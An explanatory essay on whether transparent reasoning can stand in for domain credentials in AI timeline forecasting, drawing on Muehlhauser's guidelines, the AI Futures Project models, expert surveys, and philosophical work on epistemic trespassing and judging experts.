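# Reasoning transparency in place of domain credentials in AI forecasting

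## What is reasoning transparency, and where did the norm come from?

Reasoning transparency is the norm of writing analysis so that readers can see how confident the author is, what supports each claim, and how much they should change their minds. The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy published the best-known statement of the norm in 2017, and many people who forecast the progress and risks of artificial intelligence now try to follow it. Some of the most widely read of these forecasters are generalist analysts, who write on many subjects, usually for a funder or think tank. They often lack domain credentials (degrees, posts, peer-reviewed publications, a reputation among specialists) in the fields their forecasts draw on, and they ask readers to judge their published reasoning instead.

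*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), a forecast from August 2026, is an example of such working. It estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. All three forecasters work with the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group funded by donations and grants. The simplest version of their model needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's were a current speed-up of 2 times for engineers using AI, a doubling time of five months for the gain above 1, and a speed-up of 20 times when the automated coder arrives. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

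Kokotajlo also explained where each number came from. His speed-up of 2 times lies between two conflicting estimates. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a study that it believes understates the effect, while staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average of 4 times in an internal survey. The Anthropic surveys suggest a doubling time of about three and a half months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to two researchers who felt the pace was slower. A reader who trusts the surveys more can use 3.5 months instead, and the same arithmetic gives November 2027.

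Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the forecast in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The whole team now expected an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also reported that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures implied.

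### The vocabulary of a forecast

The 2, the five months and the 20 are parameters, which are numbers that a forecaster feeds into a model. The forecaster either measures them from data or guesses them, and one model can mix both kinds. Default parameters are the values that a published model shows before the reader changes anything. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of AI becoming superhuman within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the model behind its date for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI company's coding work far faster and more cheaply than its engineers. The model starts from the time horizon of the best AI then available, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the AI completes at a set success rate. METR had measured it at 15 minutes for 80% success.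 The model also needs the time horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, which nobody can measure. Lifland estimated ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic estimated a month and a half.

Ranges that wide call for a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times, drawing each parameter at random from its stated range, to produce a spread of dates. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened; in a simulation, it has happened by then in half the runs. A long tail of late dates makes the median later than the most likely single year, and the two are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore added a note to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for advanced AI and that their medians were somewhat later.

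Forecasters seldom adopt a model's output unchanged. Their final view, after adjusting that output by judgement, is called an all-things-considered forecast. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Lifland's parameters gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder, and he moved it to mid-2032, mostly to allow for mistakes in the model and for training data shortages that it leaves out. In the August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 too confident and cut it to 60% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives his reasons). Readers can rerun the model, but they can only read a description of these adjustments. People often quote the adjusted number.

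Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely come true. A superforecaster has a top record in forecasting tournaments and is usually not a specialist in the subject being forecast. Lifland is a superforecaster, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, which says he ranks first in a forecasting initiative run by the think tank RAND. That ranking is also a credential, but in forecasting rather than in a field of research.

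### Muehlhauser's guidelines

The founding text is a set of guidelines that Luke Muehlhauser (2017) wrote for Open Philanthropy, where he had produced long reports on subjects as different as insomnia treatment and animal consciousness. He starts with the question he thinks readers bring to any analysis, "How should I update my view in response to this?" To answer it, readers need to know whether the author has presented the evidence fairly, what expertise, biases and conflicts of interest the author has, and how the author did the research, including any shortcuts. They also need to know how confident the author is in each substantive claim, what supports it and what would change the author's mind, and they need access to the data. Scientists already provide some of this through methods sections, open data and advance registration of study plans. But Muehlhauser complains that they often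 say little about how sure they are of the different claims in a paper, and that they cite entire books without page numbers.

Muehlhauser makes three main recommendations. Authors should open with a summary of the key takeaways, linked to the sections that argue for them. Throughout the document, they should indicate which considerations matter most to those takeaways. He faults his own report on carbohydrates and obesity on this point, because a reader could not tell that randomised trials had played the largest part in his conclusion. Authors should also indicate, at least for the major claims, how confident they are and what support they have.

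Writers can express confidence with a word such as "plausible" or "likely", but a number is better for important claims because readers interpret these words differently. In the insomnia report, Muehlhauser wrote that he had found about 70 systematic reviews and thought the list was fairly complete. In a footnote, he explained that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind. Muehlhauser says that readers need not assume his predictions are well calibrated, and that he gives them to be clear about what he is claiming.

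The list of kinds of support is the most distinctive part of the guidelines. The strongest kinds are another detailed analysis by the same author and careful examination of studies. Weaker kinds include shallow skimming of studies, facts that the author could or could not easily source, and expert opinion. The list continues with arguments, simple or complex, that seem strong or questionable to the author, general intuitions about how the world works, "a vague impression" from reading or conversation, and a source the author can no longer remember but recalls trusting. Muehlhauser lets authors rest a claim on any of these, even a vague impression, as long as they tell the reader. He did so himself when he guessed that a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and added that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor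 of ten.

Muehlhauser's report on consciousness provides another example. It gives probabilities that various species are conscious, along with a table comparing the species on four factors. He explained that he had generated the probabilities by intuition, then reflected on what seemed to be driving them, and only then filled in the table. Without this explanation, readers would naturally have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the factors.

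The secondary advice is more mechanical. Authors should quote the relevant passage and give the page number, keep archived copies of sources in case links break, and publish data and code. The release for the economist David Roodman's study of incarceration and crime was 800 megabytes, while another was a spreadsheet of 14 rows. If much of the evidence came from interviews, authors should publish transcripts or summaries. Muehlhauser concedes that this is often too much work, and that some experts will speak frankly only if they are anonymous.

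### GiveWell and the retreat from full disclosure

The model for reasoning transparency was GiveWell, a charity evaluator that recommends where the public should donate. Open Philanthropy began as a project within GiveWell. Muehlhauser's main example is GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides insecticide-treated bed nets. Nearly every substantive claim in the review has an endnote, a link or some other indication of what supports it. A typical one of its 125 endnotes contains a quotation from a paper, a link to a spreadsheet calculation or a passage from the written summary of an interview. The review also describes the research process and lists the questions that remain open. Muehlhauser calls it an "extreme" case that probably takes more effort than is worthwhile for most analysts, and he offers his guidelines as a way to get much of the benefit with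 less effort.

The work involved had already changed the funder's mind about disclosure. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded both organisations, at first wanted to disclose as much as possible. In 2007 he described foundations that kept their data and reasoning confidential as a pile of "mind-blowing arrogance". He recalls in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* that he then believed insight was so widely scattered that the best way to reach the truth was to broadcast one's views in detail and invite everyone to respond. By 2014 Open Philanthropy was explaining that writing about its own decisions meant writing about the organisations it funded, and that negotiating the wording with them could delay a page for weeks or months. It still thought the effort was worthwhile, partly because readers could trace any surprising claim to its source, though it doubted that any reader checked most of the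 claims.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy would stop writing in detail about every grant and would no longer aim for near-comprehensive disclosure. He argued that GiveWell should keep that aim because it makes recommendations to the public and offers transparency as a reason to follow them, whereas Open Philanthropy's job was to give money away well, and its reasons had become too complicated to publish. He had worked for more than 70 hours on two blog posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline because the underlying view rested on many long conversations with experts. Some grants also involved contested policy, where publishing a grantee's plans would help its opponents. He replaced the word "transparency" with "openness" where he could, because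 "transparency" implied completeness.

Karnofsky had also found the benefits smaller than he expected. After nearly a decade of publishing, he was hard-pressed to think of a case in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised a new and important consideration and changed the organisation's view. Good criticism came from a small circle of well-informed people who followed the work closely. He thinks his change of heart also has a less flattering partial explanation, which is that people stop needing public reasoning once they become insiders, and so value it less. Years later, the critics who found errors in AI forecasts mostly worked from published models and code, which give an outsider something more definite to test than a grant write-up does.

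Muehlhauser's guidelines came out fifteen months after this retreat and are consistent with it, since an author can follow them without disclosing everything. In one of his model passages, Karnofsky states that his view rests on a large number of undocumented conversations and that he does not expect the post to convince readers. That admission satisfies the norm. Open Philanthropy went further in the same direction when it became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organisation once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but that such "radical transparency didn't scale well". Openness is still one of its stated values but is no longer central.

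In this history, the funder never presents openness as a replacement for expertise. Muehlhauser puts the author's expertise second on his list of things a reader needs to know. His kinds of support also depend on expertise, since he separates studies the author feels "qualified to assess" from those the author feels "only weakly able to assess". Karnofsky, in the same post that cut back on disclosure, described hiring programme officers with deep expertise and putting strong weight on the views of technical advisers on AI. On this account, outsiders who write transparently tell readers that they are outsiders, and readers discount their claims accordingly. The claim that shown reasoning can replace credentials is much stronger and needs its own argument, usually that nobody is an expert in forecasting AI.

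### Five AI reports

Five publications have been the main tests of the stronger claim. Open Philanthropy staff wrote the first three, and the AI Futures Project produced the other two.

- Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, using the human brain as a yardstick, and arrives at a median of 2050 for AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution; she released the text as a draft, with a spreadsheet and code.
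- Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI divides the case for an AI-caused existential catastrophe into premises and gives each a probability; the public has the text and a set of written reviews that Open Philanthropy invited.
- Tom Davidson's takeoff model estimates how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of the relevant tasks to automating all of them; besides the text there is code and an interactive site, which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, where visitors can enter their own parameters.
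- *AI 2027* is the scenario of April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues; with it came five research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, the code of the timelines simulation, separate estimates by professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch, and a plan to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios.
- The AI Futures Model, which replaced the *AI 2027* timelines and takeoff models in December 2025, simulates how AI could automate first coding and then AI research as a whole; it runs on a public site with a full written explanation, adjustable parameters and each forecaster's own settings.

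The model's makers warn that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses", which readers who disagree can change.

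## Why might an AI forecaster not need credentials?

The argument that nobody is an expert in AI forecasting, so that a lack of credentials cannot count against a forecaster, has four steps.

1. Long-range AI forecasting is not an established discipline in which people make predictions, see the results and learn from them.
2. The question spans machine learning, economics, neuroscience and computer hardware, and nobody specialises in all of these.
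3. People with credentials in one of those fields disagree about the answer, and few of them have studied it.
4. Readers should therefore judge a forecast by its reasoning, whoever wrote it.

Karnofsky made most of this case in *AI Timelines* (2021), while he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He was defending his own estimates for "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, which he gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Many of the technical reports behind those estimates came from his own organisation, and he expected readers to ask why, if the arguments were sound, they did not hear them from experts. He answered that no expert consensus contradicted him, and that such topics "simply have no 'field' of experts devoted to studying them".

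Karnofsky supported this by listing the questions in the reports and matching each to the disciplines it needs. Comparing AI models with animal brains takes AI and neuroscience. Estimating the cost of training a very large system takes AI and curve-fitting, and judging whether the world economy could start growing by more than 30% a year takes growth economics and economic history. One report estimated the odds from little more than how long people had been trying to build such an AI and how much they had invested, which takes philosophy and probability. No job or degree covers all of these disciplines, and although AI researchers know some of them, Karnofsky compared relying on those researchers alone to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

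He also doubted that the question suits a university department. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, and mostly leave election predictions to statistical modellers. Economists explain recessions, and traders bet on prices. He thought AI forecasting is more like the work of the modellers and traders. In a footnote he conceded that climate science is an academic field that invests heavily in forecasting, so the lack of an academic field for AI forecasting may only reflect how new the question is.

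The gap remained five years later, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the subject for RAND. The review defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It found too few forecasts with known outcomes to measure anyone's calibration, no independent validation of the influential forecasting models, and a literature published mostly in blogs, forums and self-published reports. Cotra and Kokotajlo commented on the review, but so did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to change the economy slowly, so it doesn't reflect only the views of people who expect AGI soon.

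### What AI researchers say when asked for a date

The AI Futures Project gave a shorter version of the argument in December 2025, when it explained why it makes its own forecasts instead of trusting experts. It saw "nothing close to an expert consensus" and thought most experts had not considered the question in much depth. Its main evidence was a survey from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues within the previous year.

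To forecast human-level AI, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to justify, because an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

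Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents also had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have led them to give later dates. Some may not have thought of physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

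A second framing effect appeared even when the definition stayed the same. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, while the other half estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. Anyone with a settled view should describe the same curve either way. For the question about tasks, the 50% point came 17 years ahead (roughly 2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years ahead (roughly 2057) with fixed years. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to produce the much-quoted 2047 estimate.

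The respondents do not seem to have discussed their forecasts with each other either. These varied widely, yet of the subset asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% answered "not much" and 10% "a lot".

These results make it hard to treat 2047 as the collective judgment of AI researchers. They are weaker evidence for preferring a generalist's date, because Grace and colleagues did not test whether generalists answer more consistently. Grace and colleagues also drew a milder conclusion than the AI Futures Project did. They describe their respondents as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and warn that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth, but they still rank AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

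The complaint that few experts have studied the question was also fairer in 2023 than it is now. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel of experts since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its members spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers over the first three waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by the eighth wave, most of the experts expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. AGI counted as having arrived if more than half the panel would agree that it existed. Forty-four minutes is short compared with the time it takes to build a model, but the panelists have credentials and explain their reasoning.

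### Trespassing

When a question spans several fields, that can also count against the forecaster. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) describes people who are competent to judge in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When studies found no such benefit, Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

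Ballantyne defines experts as people who have enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. He treats credentials as markers of social standing rather than expertise, so an analyst without a degree could qualify. But he is most concerned with questions he calls hybridized, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, which takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography to answer. The arrival of transformative AI is another, going by Karnofsky's own list of disciplines.

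From there the two writers part. Karnofsky infers that no credential is decisive. Ballantyne infers that people who know they lack another field's evidence or skills have reason to lower their confidence, unless they can offer a defence. He considers three defences and thinks that each is rarely available:

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. That is true of astrology, but an outsider is badly placed to say it of a serious discipline.
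- The trespasser's own evidence settles the matter. It is then hard to explain why informed people still argue about it.
- The trespasser's skills carry over. Ballantyne expects this to be the commonest defence, and it is the natural one for a generalist who reasons carefully about everything.

He argues against the idea that skills carry over by citing psychologists who found that people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. Advice such as "consider both sides" is little help to someone who does not know the subject well enough to see what the other side is. He wants trespassers to show a track record in the new field, just as a classical pianist who claims to play bebop without having studied it ought to sit down and play some. Even trespassers whose skills do carry over lack the other field's evidence.

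Ballantyne thinks trespassers can respond in two respectable ways. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists and psychologists announced that free will was an illusion, or they can limit their confident answers to narrower questions. He also allows conditional claims, which state what follows if another field shows a certain thing. A forecasting model with adjustable parameters is a long conditional claim, since it gives a date *if* time horizons double at a certain rate and *if* a certain time horizon is enough. By his standard, modellers avoid trespassing until they endorse particular parameter values, as they must to make an all-things-considered forecast.

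Ballantyne accepts that people must trespass into fields outside their expertise to answer most important questions, and suggests that they "should never trespass alone". A colleague from the other field can test their answer, which becomes more reasonable if it passes. He also sees nothing wrong with people investigating a question outside their competence, as long as they do not hold confident opinions about it.

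Ballantyne's paper is about scholars who leave their home field, and he explicitly sets aside people who have no home field. That excludes some generalist analysts, though they seem to have at least as much reason for modesty. The paper clearly covers many of their critics. A professor of machine learning who gives a date for the automation of all labour is making a claim about economics, so Ballantyne's argument weakens that professor's authority as much as the analyst's.

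Other philosophers have adjusted the account. *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?* (2021) calls for an explanation that also covers people who do not admit that they are trespassing. Forecasters who follow Muehlhauser's guidelines have admitted it in print, so they are the reflective trespassers whom Ballantyne tells to lower their confidence. Levy and Varley are more lenient in *Mind the guardrails*. They argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but must also know how and to whom to defer, which means taking the opinions and debates of the other field very seriously.

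### Objections and replies

If nobody has the relevant expertise, neither does the analyst, and that is at least as good a reason to be very uncertain as it is to trust an analyst who has published a model. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations from the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A reader with no way to choose between them could reasonably spread their probability across the whole range.

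The best reply to the objection that nobody knows is that good forecasters already express wide uncertainty. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast of December 2025 gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and reached 90% only in 2085. Wide uncertainty includes early dates, so someone who says that nobody knows cannot be confident that nothing will happen soon. Karnofsky's practical case needs only a chance of about 10% within 15 years. This reply supports broad forecasts but not narrow ones. When Lifland and colleagues all named 2027 as the likely year for an AI that replaces human researchers, they needed METR's figures to support that date and could not rely on the absence of experts.

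Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who wants to wait for a proper field, in which hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. He agrees that the current discussion is small, homogeneous and insular. But he replies that there may be no time to wait, and that no true idea could go from fringe to accepted if everyone ignored ideas without a consensus behind them. He also argues that publishing is the best way to find the flaw, because an argument that gains influence attracts critics, though he admits that people with devastating counterarguments might find the whole thing too silly to answer. These are good reasons to investigate and prepare, but they do not establish how far to trust a given date, and Ballantyne could accept all of them.

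The second step of the argument is that nobody specialises in the whole question, but there can still be specialists in every part of it, and Karnofsky lists their disciplines. Amateurs do make mistakes in those parts. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* assumed that software progress does not get harder as it accumulates, and the AI Futures Project later wrote that it had not noticed the assumption. Growth economists have studied for decades how progress gets harder as it accumulates, and Davidson's takeoff model, published two years before *AI 2027*, used a type of growth model that allows for this. Correcting the error was one of two changes that together moved the forecast back by about two years.

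Open Philanthropy commissioned specialists to review its reports. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's report, economists reviewed the one on explosive growth, and academics who work on uncertainty and probability reviewed the one that used minimal information. For a report on the brain's computing power, the staff published notes from more than 20 conversations with experts. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside critique, concluded that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the underlying reports. This comes close to Ballantyne's advice to work with experts. It also reintroduces credentials, since the reviews reassure readers partly because of who wrote them. And if each reviewer covers only one part, there may be nobody checking how the parts combine to produce a single date.

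People who train AI systems for a living also learn things that they could not easily write down, some of which matter a great deal to forecasts. The AI Futures Model depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and experiments, and one of its parameters is how much more value the best researchers get from an experiment than the median researcher does. Someone who has run a laboratory has a feel for that number. Even the details of a published benchmark can be unclear to outsiders. Kokotajlo worried that METR had used more skilled people to set the human times for its longer tasks, but added "if I understand correctly".

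A defender of the outsiders can answer that a feel for building AI is different from a feel for when it will arrive, and that the survey found AI researchers did not give consistent dates. Forecasters can also ask researchers for their estimates and publish the answers. But practical knowledge does seem to help with short-range forecasts. AI experts came closer than superforecasters on the last 18 months of progress, though they too underestimated it, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Forecasters also have unwritten reasons. Kokotajlo gives weight to an "intuitive sense of where things are headed" that he says has served him well for a decade. Readers can see that he relies on it but cannot inspect it.

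The last step, judging the reasoning because credentials are missing, works only if readers can tell good reasoning from bad in fields they do not know. Ballantyne's doubts about whether skills carry over from one field to another apply to these readers too, and most of them know less neuroscience and economics than the analyst does.

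## What can a reader without expertise check?

When two specialists contradict each other, a layperson has to decide which of them to believe without knowing the subject. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether laypeople can ever make that choice with good reason. His "novice" either has no opinions about the subject or trusts them too little to judge the specialists by them. Most readers of a forecast that mixes machine learning, neuroscience and growth economics are novices in at least one of those fields. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they might use:

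- the arguments that the specialists give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other specialists;
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the degrees and posts they award;
- signs of interests and biases;
- track records.

Authors who write transparently mostly supply arguments. Those who follow Muehlhauser's guidelines also disclose their conflicts of interest and state probabilities, which let readers build a track record of each author's accuracy over time.

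### Judging the argument or the arguer

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the specialists' field and novices cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can find out. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary that novices do not know, while others are clear but novices still cannot check them. Most readers can understand the claim that the best AI completes 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, but few could confirm it. Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large part of most expert arguments. Novices also struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, especially when a rival specialist disputes it.

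Goldman says novices have direct justification for a conclusion if they have good reason to accept the premises and can see that the premises support it. If only specialists can assess the premises, novices may still get indirect justification by inferring from how one specialist argues that she knows more than her rival. For example, she may have an answer to all his evidence while he never has an answer to hers. Novices cannot tell whether her answers are correct, but her knowing more would explain the pattern, and the better-informed person is more likely to be right.

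Goldman admits that a polished debater or a well-coached witness can produce the same impression. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is more pessimistic. He cites research in which juries trusted a show of confidence more than real expertise, and he largely accepts the philosopher Alex Guerrero's argument that the public as a whole cannot reliably identify experts.

In a written exchange, readers are at least not swayed by a debater's charm or speed. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, criticized the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published, accepted some of its points and promised changes, but still disagreed about method. Readers without expertise could see that titotal knew the model well and that some of the objections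 had succeeded, but they had little basis for judging the dispute about method. It is also unclear how they should weigh a concession, which counts against a forecaster in a debate but is also a sign of honesty.

### Agreement, interests and track records

Agreement among specialists is good evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds nothing to his opinion, however many of them there are. Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule, which tells people how far new evidence should change the odds they give a hypothesis. If specialist X already endorses a hypothesis, an endorsement from specialist Y multiplies the odds by this ratio:

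P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is true) ÷ P(Y endorses it, given that X does and it is false)

Suppose Y agrees with X 80% of the time when X is right. If Y also agrees 80% of the time when X is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. If Y agrees only 40% of the time when X is wrong, the ratio is 2, and Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right. Forecasters who all start from METR's time horizons share any error in those measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

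Financial interests are easier to look up, since a novice can usually find out who pays for a forecast. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias that a whole research community shares is harder to detect, because the people who could point it out have it too.

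Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because time lets anyone check claims that only specialists could once assess. In 2001 only a specialist could say whether people in Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will know. Track records also give credentials part of their value, because once some specialists have proved themselves, novices can reasonably trust the people they train and recommend. This supports the case for forecasters without credentials, since a machine learning professor's credentials go back to successes in building AI, not in predicting it. Anyone will eventually be able to check forecasts of advanced AI too, but readers have to decide what to believe before then.

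### A forecast taken apart

In the meantime, readers have the forecast itself. Its parts differ greatly in how much a novice can do with them.

| Part of the forecast | What a patient outsider can check | What takes knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and code | Redo the sums, run the code, try extreme inputs | Very little, though code takes programming skill |
| Use of sources | Whether the cited page supports the claim, and which caveats the forecaster dropped | Whether the source is sound, and whether better ones exist |
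| Internal consistency | Whether numbers and arguments in different places agree | Whether claims that agree are also true |
| Model structure | What the model assumes, and how far another assumption moves the date | Which assumption fits the world |
| Parameter values | Which numbers are guesses, and which matter most | Whether a guess is reasonable |
| Omitted considerations | Whether the authors list any, and what critics have added | What is still missing |

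Anyone can redo Kokotajlo's calculation of August 2026 by hand. A simulation is harder to inspect, and Nguyen told the Prindle Institute that most people without training cannot follow a mathematical proof or a piece of computer code. But reading code is a general skill. titotal, a computational physicist with some familiarity with AI but "certainly no expert", could read the roughly 300 lines of code behind the *AI 2027* timelines because he builds models for a living. Changing an input and rerunning the simulation takes even less skill. A Reddit user cut the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median of 2035.

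A reader without expertise can check a forecast's sources, which mostly takes patience. *AI 2027* cited METR's finding that time horizons had recently been doubling faster, and mentioned a possible cause, the growing use of training on multi-step tasks. titotal found a warning in METR's report that this training might have given only a one-time boost. According to the report, the people who set the human times were also not top experts and did not know the tasks beforehand. Any careful reader could have found both caveats. Careful reading did not settle whether METR's measurements were sound, and titotal could only say that the work seemed decent and might contain undiscovered flaws.

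One of titotal's checks found two of the forecasters' statements consistent with each other. In one version of the timelines model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Elsewhere, the forecasters wrote that the jump from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as the jump from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each jump is roughly six doublings, so under the model the second should take about 53% as long as the first (0.9 multiplied by itself six times). The two statements therefore agree, though both could be wrong. titotal doubted that long tasks get easier in this way, partly because programmers have published far more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones, but had never worked in an AI laboratory and told readers "don't take my word on this one".

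A model's structure raises a similar problem. Infinitely many curves are "superexponential", meaning that they grow faster than an exponential. A reader without expertise can notice that the forecasters picked one of them, ask why, and see how the forecast date changes with another. But choosing the right curve takes knowledge of how AI improves, which specialists may not have either.

A reader may check nearly everything in a forecast and still be unable to check some of its parameters. Readers of Cotra's report on biological anchors could test its growth rate for computing power against public figures. They could not test its estimate of how much computation a human-level AI would need, because nobody had built one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the report's premises were impressively correct but its conclusion was about twenty years too late, so a reader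 who had confirmed the premises would still have got the wrong date. Readers also cannot see why a forecaster chose one guess over another. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten discussed whether social pressure had pushed such estimates later, and one conceded that the idea is "worryingly difficult to properly falsify".

Omissions are the hardest to check, because nothing on the page marks them. The AI Futures Project overlooked its own assumption about software progress, and a novice reader had no better chance of noticing it. Similarly, titotal could not examine the *AI 2027* team's all-things-considered forecast, because the team gave no further information about it.

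### Does explaining make experts worse?

So far, more disclosure has only helped the reader. Nguyen argues that it also has a cost, which falls on the quality of the expert's work. He is concerned with public transparency, meaning arrangements that open expert work to assessment by people outside the field. His argument has four steps:

1. Public transparency requires experts to justify what they do to non-experts.
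2. Many of the experts' real reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to give reasons that non-experts can follow.
4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what experts say and do.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that some reasons are unavailable to non-experts. Some reasons take training to assess even when an expert has written them out in full, as in the evaluation of a climate model. Others cannot be fully written out. For example, a skilled paediatrician can see at a glance that a baby is ill from a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that no checklist captures. Nguyen argues that the more strictly outsiders insist on explicit reasons, the more they force experts to reason like beginners.

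He describes three distortions, from mild to severe. In deception, experts act on their real reasons and invent others for the public. This worried the philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose criticism of transparency he builds on. In limitation, experts do only what they can publicly justify. In guidance, they start to use the public justification as their own reason for acting. For example, when members of the US Congress suspected the National Endowment for the Arts of favouritism, they complained that the plays it funded did badly at the box office, which people can check without the expertise needed to judge artistic merit. An agency under limitation would still choose the best plays, but only from those likely to sell reasonably well. Under guidance, it would choose plays because they would sell.

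A forecaster could go wrong in the same three ways. One might build a model to justify a date that came from intuition. Another might leave out any view that doesn't fit into a model. A third might come to think only about quantities with public data, such as time horizons, and neglect whatever nobody has measured. But Muehlhauser's guidelines, which accept an openly labelled intuition, put less pressure on experts than the arrangements Nguyen describes, in which donors, legislators and administrators have power over the experts' funding. The pressure on forecasters comes from readers who are more impressed by a simulation than by a labelled intuition.

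In *Epistemic Legibility* (2022), Elizabeth, who blogs at Aceso Under Glass and publishes checks of the claims in nonfiction books, calls a work legible if readers can easily see which claims its conclusion depends on and how to check them. A legible work can still be wrong. If someone gives an exact figure for England's GDP in 1700, along with the method and the tax records behind it, the figure may be badly wrong, but a critic can say why. Someone who disputes a vague claim such as "Historically, England was rich" has to imagine every reason its author might have had and answer them all, which often takes more work than the original argument did.

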